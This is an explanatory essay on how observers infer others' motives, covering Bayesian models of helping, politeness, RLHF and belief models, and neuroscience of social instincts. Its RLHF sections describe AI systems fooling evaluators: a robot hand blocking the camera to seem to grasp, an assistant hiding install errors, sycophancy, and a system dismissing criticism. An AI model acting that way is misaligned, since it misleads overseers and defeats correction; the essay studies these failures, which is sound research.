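An assistant that wrongly assumes Ana knows Ben's tastes gets the result in the last row. If the assistant is unsure what she believes, the booking also raises its probability that she thinks Ben loves karaoke from 0.5 to 0.75.

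The three weights are hard to separate because one action often serves all of them. If Ben is in hospital and wants his garden watered, Ana can water it and tell him so. He then has what he wanted, stops worrying and thinks well of her. The assistant would learn more if she watered the garden and never mentioned it, or if she calmed him by saying it was watered when it wasn't.

### Helping and hindering

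A wish for someone else to get what they want is the easiest of these goals to formalise. Ullman, Baker and colleagues did so in *Help or Hinder* (2009) by giving one agent a reward that depends on another's:

Helper's reward = ρ × the other agent's expected reward − the cost of the helper's own action

The number ρ measures how much the helper cares about the other agent. If ρ is negative, the helper is instead a hinderer, who gains when the other agent loses. The helper calculates the other agent's expected reward from its own model of how that agent plans. This formula covers pushing someone towards a goal, clearing the path and stepping aside, so nobody has to list the ways of helping.

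To test it, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of two figures in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small figure wanted to reach one of these, but about 40% of its moves failed. The large figure always moved as it intended and could push the small one. In half of the scenarios, it could also push a boulder. The large figure might want to reach the flower or the tree, or to help or hinder the small figure. The videos covered 24 scenarios, each stopped at four points. After each of the 96 clips, the adults chose the goal they thought the large figure had.

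The inverse planning model inferred both figures' goals together, without being given the small figure's goal. Ullman and colleagues compared it with a model that used ten movement cues, such as the distance between the figures, weighted to fit people's answers. The table gives each model's correlation with those answers.

| Goal of the large figure | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
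| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues were slightly better for object goals, since a figure that keeps approaching the tree probably wants the tree. They also worked as well as inverse planning for distinguishing social goals from object goals. But they worked poorly for distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. A push looks much the same in both cases, and whether it helps depends on where the small figure wants to go. The cues also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted them to scenarios without a boulder and tested them on scenarios with one, the correlation was 0.42.

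In one scenario, the small figure was already close to the flower when the large one came up and pushed it a step nearer. People took the push as strong evidence of helping, but in the inverse planning model it was not. Moving cost the large figure 1 and standing still cost 0.1, so a helper with a ρ of 2 would push only if this added more than 0.45 to the small figure's expected reward, and the small figure would probably have reached the flower soon anyway. People seem to count a gesture as help even when it achieves little, and Ullman and colleagues note that people also help with goals that are unlikely to succeed.

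In this model, the large figure cares only about whether the small one gets what it wants. It doesn't care how the small figure feels or what the small figure thinks of the large one, so the model doesn't need to distinguish kindness from a wish to look kind.

### Kindness, credit and guilt

Now suppose that Ana gives Ben an expensive present in front of all the guests. She may be kind, or she may want credit. If the assistant starts with even odds, and either motive would lead her to give the present with probability 0.8, the probability that she is kind is now:

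0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

The present has told the assistant nothing about her motive, and a hundred more like it would tell it nothing either.

The two motives lead to different behaviour if Ana can give only anonymously. A kind person still gives with probability 0.8, but a person who wants credit gives with probability 0.2. If Ana gives, the probability that she is kind rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A second anonymous present, chosen independently, would raise it to 0.94. If she doesn't give at the first chance, the probability that she is kind falls to 0.2.

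Guilt aversion, the wish not to give people less than they expect, is a third possible motive. Simple guilt depends on whether Ben was expecting a present, not on whether he knows who sent it. In the table, the probability of a present under each motive is 0.8 if that motive gives the sender a reason to send one in that situation, and 0.2 if not. The three motives start out equally likely.

| The present | Kind | Wants credit | Avoids guilt | Probability of kindness afterwards |
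|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, expected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Anonymous, expected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Public, unexpected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Anonymous, unexpected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |

Most birthday presents belong in the top row. To tell the motives apart, the assistant has to see Ana in situations where they would lead her to act differently, and such situations are uncommon in ordinary life.

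An anonymous present is also informative only if Ana believes nobody she wants to impress will find out about it. If she knows the assistant can see her orders and wants it to think well of her, she has the same reason to give as she would in front of the guests. The probability that a credit-seeker would give then rises towards 0.8, and the present is no longer informative.

### Reputation on a game show

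In the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players secretly chose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Stealing never earned a player less money than splitting, yet players split about half the time. They might have done so out of kindness, concern for their reputations, or both. They had promised each other to split, and an audience was watching.

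*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) modelled what viewers infer from such a choice. Each player in the model has three basic weights: one for money, one for not getting more than the other player, and one for not getting less. Three more weights measure how much the player cares what people will conclude about the first three.

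To calculate the value of a good reputation, the player has to imagine what basic weights a viewer would infer from her choice. Suppose viewers would estimate a player's concern for fairness at 0.7 after a split and 0.3 after a steal. A player who wants to look fair then has a reason to split, even if she would happily take the whole pot in private. The researchers therefore had an observer infer the motives of a player who is predicting what viewers will infer.

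Online participants read that a player had split or stolen and then rated that player's motives. When a player split, participants thought he cared less about money and more about both not taking more than his share and being seen as someone who wouldn't take advantage of the other player. The model made very similar inferences. As with the present given in public, a single split is evidence for both fairness and a wish to look fair, but it can't show which mattered more.

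Houlihan and colleagues then used the inferred motives to predict how a player would feel. Their model compares what the player got with what he wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. The researchers used the judgements of 554 people, who saw pots ranging from $2 to $207,365, to learn how these comparisons relate to 20 emotions. They tested the model on another 1,512 people, who had also read something about each player.

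The model's predictions agreed with people's at 0.854, where 1 means exact agreement. If the other player stole, the model and people both predicted more envy from a player who had split and more regret from one who had stolen. The predictions also depended on the individual. When a software engineer and a city councillor had each split and lost everything, the model and people predicted more envy from the engineer, because he seemed to mind more about ending up behind. Monetary motives alone could not reproduce the predictions, and social motives contributed to nearly every emotion.

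These figures measure agreement with observers. Nobody checked how the players felt, and Houlihan and colleagues say they were modelling people's intuitive theory of emotion rather than testing whether it is accurate. If the theory is roughly right, reactions could help distinguish motives that actions don't. Suppose the card falls off Ana's present and Ben thanks his brother for the present. If Ana wanted credit, she should be annoyed, although she may be good at hiding it. If she only wanted to please Ben, she should mind much less.

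### Kindness or dislike of inequality

Motives can be hard to separate even when reputation plays no part. In a standard dictator game, one person decides how to split a fixed sum with another. Each pound she gives away, up to half, makes the other person richer and narrows the gap between them. So she may give because she wants the other person to have more, or because she dislikes unequal outcomes.

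A choice between two payments can distinguish these motives if the total can vary. Suppose Ana chooses how much Ben gets, and she gets 3 whatever she chooses. If Ben can get 1 or 3, she would choose 3 out of either kindness or a dislike of inequality. If he can get 3 or 5, she would choose 5 out of kindness but 3 out of a dislike of inequality.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, built their experiments on choices like these, with each payoff in the main one drawn at random from 1 to 5. A simplified version of the utility they estimated is:

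U = V_self × own payoff + V_other × other's payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

V_other measures altruism, α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. Stanley and colleagues call β guilt, but it does not involve letting down someone's expectations. In their Utility Bayesian Model, an observer starts with a probability distribution over another person's weights and updates it after each choice that person makes.

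Stanley and colleagues first asked 83 students to predict the choices of four programmed characters. One valued both players' payoffs, one valued only its own, one wanted to gain while the other player lost, and one wanted to lose. The Bayesian model, using only the two payoff weights, had an error score of 5,811 in predicting the students' answers, compared with 13,272 for guessing. They also tried more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types, such as selfish or competitive, and the best of these had an error score of about 8,470. So the students seem to have placed the characters on a graded scale. Such a scale suits an assistant trying to estimate how kind Ana is, since she probably has several motives at once.

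In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. Stanley and colleagues fitted 526 different utility functions to the results. The best-fitting function had separate terms for altruism, being ahead and being behind, and exponents that let large amounts count for proportionately more or less than small ones. Removing altruism worsened the function's score by about 442 points on a measure of fit that also penalises complexity, where a difference of 10 counts as decisive.

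Stanley and colleagues argue that in a model with no term for altruism, concern for others will look like a dislike of inequality. The choice between 3 and 5 shows how the two can differ. The drop of 442 points shows that the altruism term improves the fit, but the researchers did not separately test which other terms capture concern for others when the altruism term is missing.

They also report that, among the 30 people who put positive weight on both payoffs, the average person valued their own about nine times as much as the other player's. A few people with almost no concern for others can push an average of ratios very high. On average, these 30 gave about 75% of the combined weight to themselves, or about three to one. A third of all the choosers put negative weight on the other player's payoff. Some of them may have been acting strategically, because they could meet the same partner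 again. All of them were dealing with strangers, so Ana's weight on Ben could be very different.

The students' own altruism was almost unrelated to the altruism they expected from others, with a correlation of 0.03. This is evidence against false consensus in this setting. It also means an assistant could not work out what Ana expects of Ben's friends from her own generosity.

### Differences that no choice reveals

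Some sets of weights predict the same choice in every case. Here are two people described by the simplified formula above.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own payoff | 1 | 1.3 |
| Weight on the other's payoff | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Utility when ahead | 0.7 × own + 0.6 × other's | 0.7 × own + 0.6 × other's |
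| Utility when behind | 1.3 × own | 1.3 × own |

The first person is an altruist who also dislikes inequality in either direction. The second dislikes being ahead but doesn't otherwise care about the other person's payoff. They would make the same choice between any two payments, so we could never tell them apart by collecting more data of this kind.

Stanley and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in formulas with a single term for the difference between two payoffs. They write that separate terms for being ahead and behind remove it, but the table shows that this is not true of a formula without exponents. The exponents in their best formula do remove the ambiguity, and in simulations that formula recovered altruism well, with a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated values. But two of its three exponents were the hardest parameters to recover, with correlations of 0.39 and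 0.37.

This affects how to read one of their main findings, that people dislike being ahead more than being behind. Some of that apparent dislike could be plain altruism. Stanley and colleagues suggest something similar, that a dislike of being ahead may really be a willingness to raise others to one's own level.

The assistant also can't tell from Ana's choices whether she values Ben's total utility or only his private enjoyment. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her choices are consistent with any motives unless the assistant assumes something about how she plans.

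A different kind of choice can sometimes reveal which of two motives a person has. Ana may want Ben to be happy, or she may want the pleasure of thinking that he is. While she can see him, both motives lead her to do the same things. But if she had to choose between making him happy without ever finding out and being falsely told that he is happy, the first motive would favour making him happy and the second would favour the lie. The assistant could ask her which she would choose, though she might give the answer that makes her look kinder.

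### Motives in what people say

What people say is also evidence of what they want for one another. If Ben reads Ana a bad poem and asks what she thought, she may want him to know the truth, to feel good and to think well of her. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, gave each of these goals a weight in a formula for choosing words:

U(words) = ω_inf × ln P(true quality | words) + ω_soc × E[quality | words] + ω_pres × ln P(φ | words) − cost of the words

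The probabilities and the average are based on the listener's beliefs just after he hears the words. The first term is higher when he is likely to work out what the speaker really thinks. The second is higher when the words make him think his poem is good. In the third, φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants him to see in her, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The formula subtracts slightly more for longer phrases.

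To calculate the third term, the speaker has to imagine a listener who wonders whether she is just being nice, and who therefore judges the poem and the speaker together. Suppose half of all poems are good, and half of all speakers are honest and the other half are kind. Honest speakers call good poems "amazing" and bad ones "terrible", while kind speakers call every poem "amazing". If Ben hears "terrible", he knows that the poem is bad and the speaker is honest. If he hears "amazing", the probability that the poem is good is two thirds, and so is the probability that the speaker is kind.

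An assistant that has read the poem is better placed than Ben to infer Ana's motives. If the poem is bad, "amazing" shows that Ana is being kind. If it is good, both kinds of speaker would say the same thing, so her praise reveals no more about her motives than the present given in public did.

Yoon and colleagues use the third term to explain indirect speech. A speaker who wants only to seem honest should be blunt, and one who wants only to seem kind should praise the poem warmly. A speaker who wants to seem both has a reason to say something like "it wasn't amazing", admitting that the poem has faults without saying how bad it is.

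*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* gave 202 people 12 scenarios each, covering four levels of work quality and three aims (to be informative, to be kind or to be both). For each scenario, they chose from eight phrases, four of which were negations. People who were trying to be both informative and kind used more negations for bad work than people with a single aim. The model with all three goals fitted people's choices better than versions with fewer, which supports including self-presentation as a goal. But the participants chose what a character with a stated aim would say, so their answers may reflect shared ideas about politeness more than what they say to their friends.

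### Measuring the trade-offs of language models

Researchers can run the same inference on an AI system. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models similar scenarios with the same eight phrases and estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices. They also asked each model which phrases were true of which ratings, so as not to mistake an unusual understanding of "not bad" for an unusual goal.

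The systems tested were from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, date from 2024 and 2025, and are no longer current. Systems that reasoned briefly before answering had a φ about 0.23 higher than those that did not, which means they chose words that made the speaker seem more honest and less kind. A larger reasoning budget made no significant difference beyond that. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the estimates in the expected directions, but much further than they did for people.

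Murthy and colleagues suggested that a sycophantic system, one that tells people what they want to hear, would put a lot of weight on how it comes across and try to seem kind, while putting little weight on informing people or on their feelings. They found this pattern when they told systems to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. That instruction nearly asks for flattery, so the result shows that the measure responds to flattery, but not that it would detect flattery in a system that nobody had told to flatter. The researchers propose testing the measure on systems trained to be sycophantic.

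They also followed the weights during training in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on each of two collections of preferred and rejected answers. UltraFeedback contains machine-made judgements that favour following instructions and telling the truth, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used two training methods, one that learns directly from the pairs of answers and one that learns from a separate reward model's scores, for eight combinations in all.

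The largest changes came in the first quarter of this training. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on informing, while training on HH-RLHF generally increased the weight on feelings. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama throughout, and training on the same data did not make the two converge. If this holds more widely, developers who want a different balance between honesty and kindness may have to change what happens before preference training.

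Two starting models and a single pass through the data are limited evidence for this conclusion. Murthy and colleagues add that they first trained every model to imitate the preferred answers, which may have reduced the differences between the models. The reward model had also learned partly from the same two collections, so the two training methods may look more alike here than they would elsewhere.

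Choosing from eight phrases is also a narrow test of politeness, since people can also be polite by complimenting, hedging or changing the subject. Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* compared people with language models on both choosing from a list and writing their own replies. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects from earlier research on polite speech. The two models that Murthy and colleagues followed through training were about a tenth of that size.

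## Can human feedback be read through a model of what the evaluator believes?

The preference training that Murthy and colleagues tracked in two small models is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The developers then train the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

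But people score what they believe happened. In an early example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand trained on human comparisons to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. Evaluators rewarded it because it looked as if it was holding the ball.

The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This works if someone has noticed the trick and can provide a better picture, but Ana has no better way to observe Ben's enjoyment. She rates the evenings her assistant arranges by how much she thinks Ben enjoyed them. If the assistant pressures Ben into smiling and she believes the smile is sincere, she will reward the assistant for pressuring him.

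Another approach is to allow for the evaluator's mistakes when interpreting her scores. This requires a human belief model, a formal description of what she believes an AI system did, given what she saw.

### Beliefs about everything that happened

The standard theory of RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. If two courses of events are worth G₁ and G₂ to her, the probability that she prefers the first is:

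P(she prefers the first) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (G₁ − G₂)))

As in inverse planning, β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If β is 1 and she prefers the first 73% of the time, then G₁ is higher than G₂ by 1. With enough comparisons, a learner can work out the value of every course of events, apart from a constant that doesn't affect what the system should do.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) replaces each G with its average over everything the evaluator thinks might have happened, given what she saw. A learner that still uses the original formula will learn how good things look to her, and developers who train a system on the result will train it to look good. Looking good and being good would be the same for an evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system tends to behave, but no real evaluator is like that.

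In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to her, a failure with the error message hidden is worth −6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log shows no error, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The expected value is then −1.2, so she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, even though it is worse by her own standards.

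A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs can correct for some of this. But a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant arranged to hide errors. Suppose she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely and values a log of a successful installation at 5. The open installation might be worth 6 to her and the secretive one 4, or the other way round, and she would make the same choices in both cases. If she actually values the open one more but the learner infers the reverse, it will teach the assistant to hide errors even though its model of her beliefs is accurate.

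Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, but the corrected version found it in three simulations. In two of these, the assistant had to install a package that normally leaves no message when the installation succeeds. When the evaluator readily assumed success, ordinary RLHF taught the assistant to skip the installation. When the evaluator was suspicious, ordinary RLHF taught the assistant to produce a long log that the evaluator didn't want to read. With the correction, the assistant installed the package quietly both times. Lang and colleagues attribute the third success to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would leave the values ambiguous. In the fourth simulation, the assistant still hid errors even with the correction.

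They also constructed a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. So knowing the evaluator's beliefs doesn't guarantee an improvement if the learner still has to guess which of the values that fit the feedback is right.

A more practical difficulty is that these beliefs cover whole sequences of states. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each moment, ten moments can unfold in 2^100 ways, too many for a person watching a robot hand to have a belief about each one. Lang and colleagues suggested modelling only what people believe about the features they care about.

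### Beliefs about the features that matter

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed this suggestion. They describe a course of events by its features, such as "ball grasped", each of which is present with some strength. The strength might be 1 if the hand is holding the ball firmly, 0 if it isn't holding it, and something in between for a loose grip. The evaluator puts a value on each feature. She also believes each feature to be present with some strength, and she may be wrong. Two sums connect these quantities:

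Actual worth = sum over all features of (value × actual strength)

Evaluator's score = sum over all features of (value × believed strength)

A learner that knows the believed strengths can work out the evaluator's values from the scores. Because the same values apply to the actual strengths, the learner can then combine the two to judge what really happened.

Suppose an evaluator scores clips of the robot hand instead of comparing them in pairs, and gives a clip 0 if she thinks nothing good or bad happened in it. She values a grasped ball at 10 and does not care whether the hand is merely in front of the ball.

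| Clip | Actual strengths | Believed strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | Grasped 1, in front 0 | Grasped 1, in front 0 | 10 |
| The hand only stands in front of the ball | Grasped 0, in front 1 | Grasped 1, in front 0 | 10 |

The usual method attributes scores to what actually happened. In the second clip, the only feature was "hand in front of ball", so the learner infers that this feature is worth 10. The robot can then get as high a score from the trick as from a real grasp. Under Lang and Forré's method, the learner attributes the same 10 to what the evaluator thought she was seeing, and infers that "ball grasped" is worth 10.

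### When the scores settle the values

The learner still can't tell from these two clips what "hand in front of ball" is worth to her. She never believed this was happening, so its value was multiplied by 0 each time. That value could be 0, 10 or 1,000 without changing either score. If the learner guesses 1,000, the robot will keep its hand in front of the ball permanently.

One more clip resolves this. With OpenAI's white lines in the picture, the evaluator can see that the hand is only in front of the ball, and she scores the clip 0. The learner can now infer both values. It can also infer that the trick was worth nothing in the clips without lines, although she gave it 10. A better picture is therefore useful even if the researchers can provide it for only a few clips.

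Lang and Forré prove a general condition under which the ambiguity disappears. Each course of events that can occur has a list of the strengths of all the features. If each of these lists is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator sometimes believes, where weights can be negative, then her scores determine what every course of events is worth. This is because the worth of a course of events is the same weighted sum of her scores. They call a belief model that meets this condition complete.

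The evaluator doesn't have to see, or even imagine, every combination of features. Suppose she scores one clip 12 because she thinks the hand grasped and lifted the ball, and another 10 because she thinks the hand only grasped it. The learner can subtract 10 from 12 and conclude that lifting the ball without grasping it, by scooping it up, would be worth 2.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator doesn't notice a flaw in computer code. Suppose she values a working program at 10 and a security flaw at −30. In a thousand-line program she misses the flaw and gives a score of 10. In a ten-line program she spots the same kind of flaw and gives −20. If the learner knows which flaws she notices, it can infer from the two scores that a flaw is worth −30 to her, so the long program was worth −20. But if she never notices this kind of flaw, its believed strength is always 0, and the learner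 can't tell from her scores whether she minds it.

Ana's ratings, like her choices, rarely show whether she wants Ben to be happy or only wants to think that he is. Whenever she rates a party, she gives "Ben is happy" and "Ana thinks Ben is happy" about the same probability, so the assistant can't learn how much she values each one, however many parties she rates. It could find out by asking her to rate an imaginary evening where Ben has a wonderful time but she goes home thinking he was bored.

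### A model that covers the right one

So far the learner has needed to know which features the evaluator has in mind. Lang and Forré show that a model with different features can be enough if it covers the true belief model. Roughly, this means that each of the evaluator's features is a fixed weighted sum of the model's features, with the same weights for actual and believed strengths.

Suppose that by "ball grasped" she means half "fingers closed round the ball" and half "ball moves with the hand". Valuing grasping at 10 is then the same as valuing each of the other two at 5. A learner with only those two features will explain all her scores correctly. If its model is also complete, it will correctly judge what really happened, even though nothing in the model stands for grasping alone. The learner can also have features she doesn't value, because it can give them a value of 0.

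Each extra feature, though, adds an unknown value, so the evaluator's beliefs have to vary in more ways before her scores determine all the unknowns. A model with a separate feature for every possible clip would cover any set of values, but the learner could then infer almost nothing about one clip from praise for another. A useful model needs enough features to include what she cares about, but few enough that her feedback can determine how much she values each one.

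Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal features of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. These networks have already learned a great many features. A learner could record the features that are active when the network processes everything that happened, and use these as the actual strengths. The believed strengths are the features as they would be if the evaluator were right about what happened. A simple way to approximate them would be to run the network on only what she saw. The learner would fit values to her scores using the believed strengths, then apply those values to the actual strengths.

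If this worked, it would also help with grounding. Nobody would have to search through thousands of unlabelled features for the one that means "grasped", because fitting the values to the scores would find the right combination. But the network must represent what the evaluator cares about as a weighted sum of its features, and those features must keep their meaning when the network is shown less. It must also make the same mistakes she does. If it detected the trick from a shadow on the table, its features would indicate that the hand was in front of the ball, while she believed the hand had grasped it. The learner would then repeat the original mistake and credit her praise to the trick.

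Lang and Forré's theoretical paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments with people or trained networks, and they call for tests of the proposal.

### What a teacher thinks the machine knows

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on a related question. Its machine learner has a second-order theory of mind, so it can model what a human teacher thinks it knows. The learner tries to correct the teacher's beliefs by telling her what it still doesn't know, rather than adjusting for her mistakes when it interprets her teaching.

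The teacher has to convey a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule might send red cards to the first bin and blue cards to the second, while green cards can go in either. The teacher places one card at a time, and after each card the learner makes a statement about the rule. For example, it might say that it is unsure whether colour matters. The teacher stops when she is certain that the learner knows the rule.

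Callaghan and colleagues expected teachers to make two kinds of mistake. A teacher with the red and blue rule in mind may keep playing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out shape or number. She may also expect the learner to talk about the rule she is teaching, and so misread what it has understood. The learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strong these biases are, and gives more weight to the ones that predict the cards she plays. When it infers that she is wrong about what it knows, it says what she seems to want it to learn and names an alternative it hasn't ruled out.

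With simulated teachers, the learner ended up assigning a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of a biased teacher and 0.9 to the correct model of an unbiased one. The researchers then recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, each of whom taught three learners. One learner used the second-order model, and the other two had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also let those two make two statements at once, either when the second-order model would have done so or at random times.

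The main measure was how much information each card gave, as a share of what the best available card would have given. After two-part feedback, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. Timing also mattered. After a single statement, where all the learners said the same kind of thing, people taught both the second-order learner and the learner that used the second-order model's timing better than the one with random timing.

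Other benefits were small or absent. Participants placed somewhat fewer cards before they successfully finished teaching the second-order learner, but the overall difference among the three learners was not statistically significant. The researchers found no difference in session length or in the number of cards participants placed after the learner knew the rule. Participants rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they weren't more confident that it understood them, and many said that the three learners seemed the same.

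So a rough model of a person's beliefs about a machine can improve what the person teaches it. However, the study measured how well people taught, not whether the learner was right about what they believed. The teachers also had a known rule to convey and earned a bonus for doing it efficiently. Ana's assistant would have to learn her values and her beliefs at the same time, with no known answers to check its conclusions against.

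### If the belief model is wrong

For the earlier model of whole sequences, Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the same error can be harmless or serious, depending on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs separate the features.

Suppose again that grasping is worth 10 to the evaluator and lifting is worth 2. In the first clip, she is sure that the hand grasped and lifted the ball, so she scores it 12. In the second, she is sure that the hand grasped the ball but less sure that the hand lifted it. In both rows of the table, the learner overestimates her belief that the hand lifted the ball by 0.09.

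| Her belief in "lifted" in the second clip | Her score | What the learner assumes she believes | Inferred value of grasping | Inferred value of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.09 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 11.8 | 0.99 | −8 | 20 |

In the second row, her beliefs about the two clips are so similar that the learner has to explain a drop of 0.2 in her score by a difference of only 0.01 in what she believed. It infers that she loves lifting and dislikes grasping. Her values were not technically ambiguous, because an exact belief model would have recovered them. Lang and Forré's covering theorem has the same weakness because it requires exact covering, and they list a theory of approximate covering as still missing.

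A wrong belief model can also lead a system to explain away criticism. Suppose Ana's assistant assumes that she usually underestimates how much Ben enjoys himself. If she gives a low rating to a party where he was plainly miserable, the assistant can dismiss the rating as a mistake and arrange another party like it. Ordinary RLHF would at least have taught it to stop. The evaluator should therefore be able to correct the belief model, and the system should treat her complaints as evidence about whether the model is right.

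The model may also leave out a belief that affects the evaluator's scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers her beliefs about what happened, while *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers her beliefs about what the agent will be able to do. For example, she might prefer a short path along a cliff to a longer one inland because she assumes that the robot will walk perfectly once trained. Even if she sees both paths accurately, her preference for the cliff could be disastrous if the trained robot still stumbles.

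### Where the belief model would come from

The learner can't work out both the evaluator's beliefs and her values from her scores alone. If she gives 10 to the clip of the trick, she may think the hand grasped the ball and value grasping, or she may have noticed the trick and liked it. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. More scores of the same kind won't solve it, so the learner needs separate evidence about what she believed.

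Such evidence is easier to get for beliefs than for values. The researchers can ask the evaluator whether the hand grasped the ball and check her answer against a second camera. They could do this for a few hundred clips, learn when she is fooled, and use that to interpret her scores on the rest. Her answers are less useful when the system is far more capable than she is, because the researchers may not know what she has missed either.

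The method isn't simply circular, because it uses knowledge of what people conclude from what they see to learn what they value. For the robot hand, the knowledge needed is mostly about cameras and geometry. Callaghan and colleagues needed more, and had to decide in advance which two biases their learner would look for. In Ana's case, the assistant needs to know what she concludes from Ben's smile, his early departure and his thank-you message. That is her theory of mind about Ben, and an assistant that could model it well would already understand a good deal about people.

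Lang and colleagues mention ways to do without a belief model. Developers could combine a few expensive evaluations by people who see everything with many cheap ones by people who don't. Evaluators could also question the system about what it did, but someone would then have to translate the system's concepts into the evaluators' own, which is the pointers problem again.

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Ana believes, it would also need to know the actual strength of each feature, including "Ben is happy", to use the values it has inferred. In a simulation, researchers can look up whether the hand is holding the ball, but at the party the assistant has to estimate Ben's happiness from much the same signs that Ana sees. If his polite smile fools the assistant too, the actual and believed strengths in its model will agree, and it will find nothing to correct in her praise.

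## How does a human brain come to care what others feel, and could a machine's reward function copy it?

Ana came to care whether Ben enjoys her parties without anyone scoring them. If researchers knew how her brain came to care, they might be able to build a similar concern into a machine's reward function without inferring it from choices or ratings.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, offers a hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with roughly random connections and builds a world model from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows a genetic plan. It contains the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, so it acts as a reward function.

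### Concepts without labels

Genes can make pain unpleasant because nerves carry pain signals to the Steering Subsystem along fixed routes. Ana has no such route for Ben's boredom. Her cortex represents it with a pattern of activity that she learned over years of experience with Ben, parties and politeness. Someone else's brain would use a different pattern. Nothing labels these patterns, so Ana's genes can't specify the right one.

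In an example from Byrnes, Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute. You would react quite differently if Jun had said the same about Fang. The two remarks sound alike and involve the same kinds of concepts, so a simple innate detector could not distinguish them.

Learning alone doesn't explain it either. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes points out that a learning algorithm needs some signal of when it is right, and Ana's brain has no sensor for what Ben feels. Designers face the same difficulty in grounding a machine's reward. But evolution seems to have produced a solution, since people do care about one another.

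### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes starts with innate detectors for other people, which are brainstem circuits that respond to faces, voices, touch and gait. These circuits are crude and make mistakes, but they can switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking about a person".

The next ingredient is a set of predictors, small learning circuits that use the cortex's activity to anticipate reactions in the Steering Subsystem. If a spider runs across the floor and an innate detector makes Ana jumpy, a predictor learns which of her concepts were active at the time. So she later becomes jumpy when someone tells her there is a spider behind her. In the same way, thinking about Ben can switch on the person signal when he isn't there.

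Some predictors learn about Ana's own feelings. When she is stressed, her cortex represents the stress with one of its unlabelled patterns, while her Steering Subsystem registers the bodily reaction directly. A predictor learns that the pattern goes with the reaction. This gives her cortex's concept of stress a label that the Steering Subsystem can use, even though learning that feeling stressed predicts being stressed seems trivial.

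When Ana notices Ben, the person signal draws her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, her concepts of feelings no longer have to match what she feels, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Ben. If he seems bored to her, the pattern for boredom becomes active, and the predictor trained on her own boredom signals it to the Steering Subsystem.

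| | Ana attends to her own body | Ana has just noticed Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What her concepts of feelings have to fit | Signals from her body | What she sees and knows of Ben |
| Whether the predictor is learning | Yes | No |
| What its output indicates | What she feels | What Ben seems to feel |

The predictor has to stop learning while Ana thinks about Ben. Otherwise the difference between the boredom it detected in Ben and Ana's own cheerful state would count as an error, and correcting that error would gradually train the predictor not to respond to boredom in other people.

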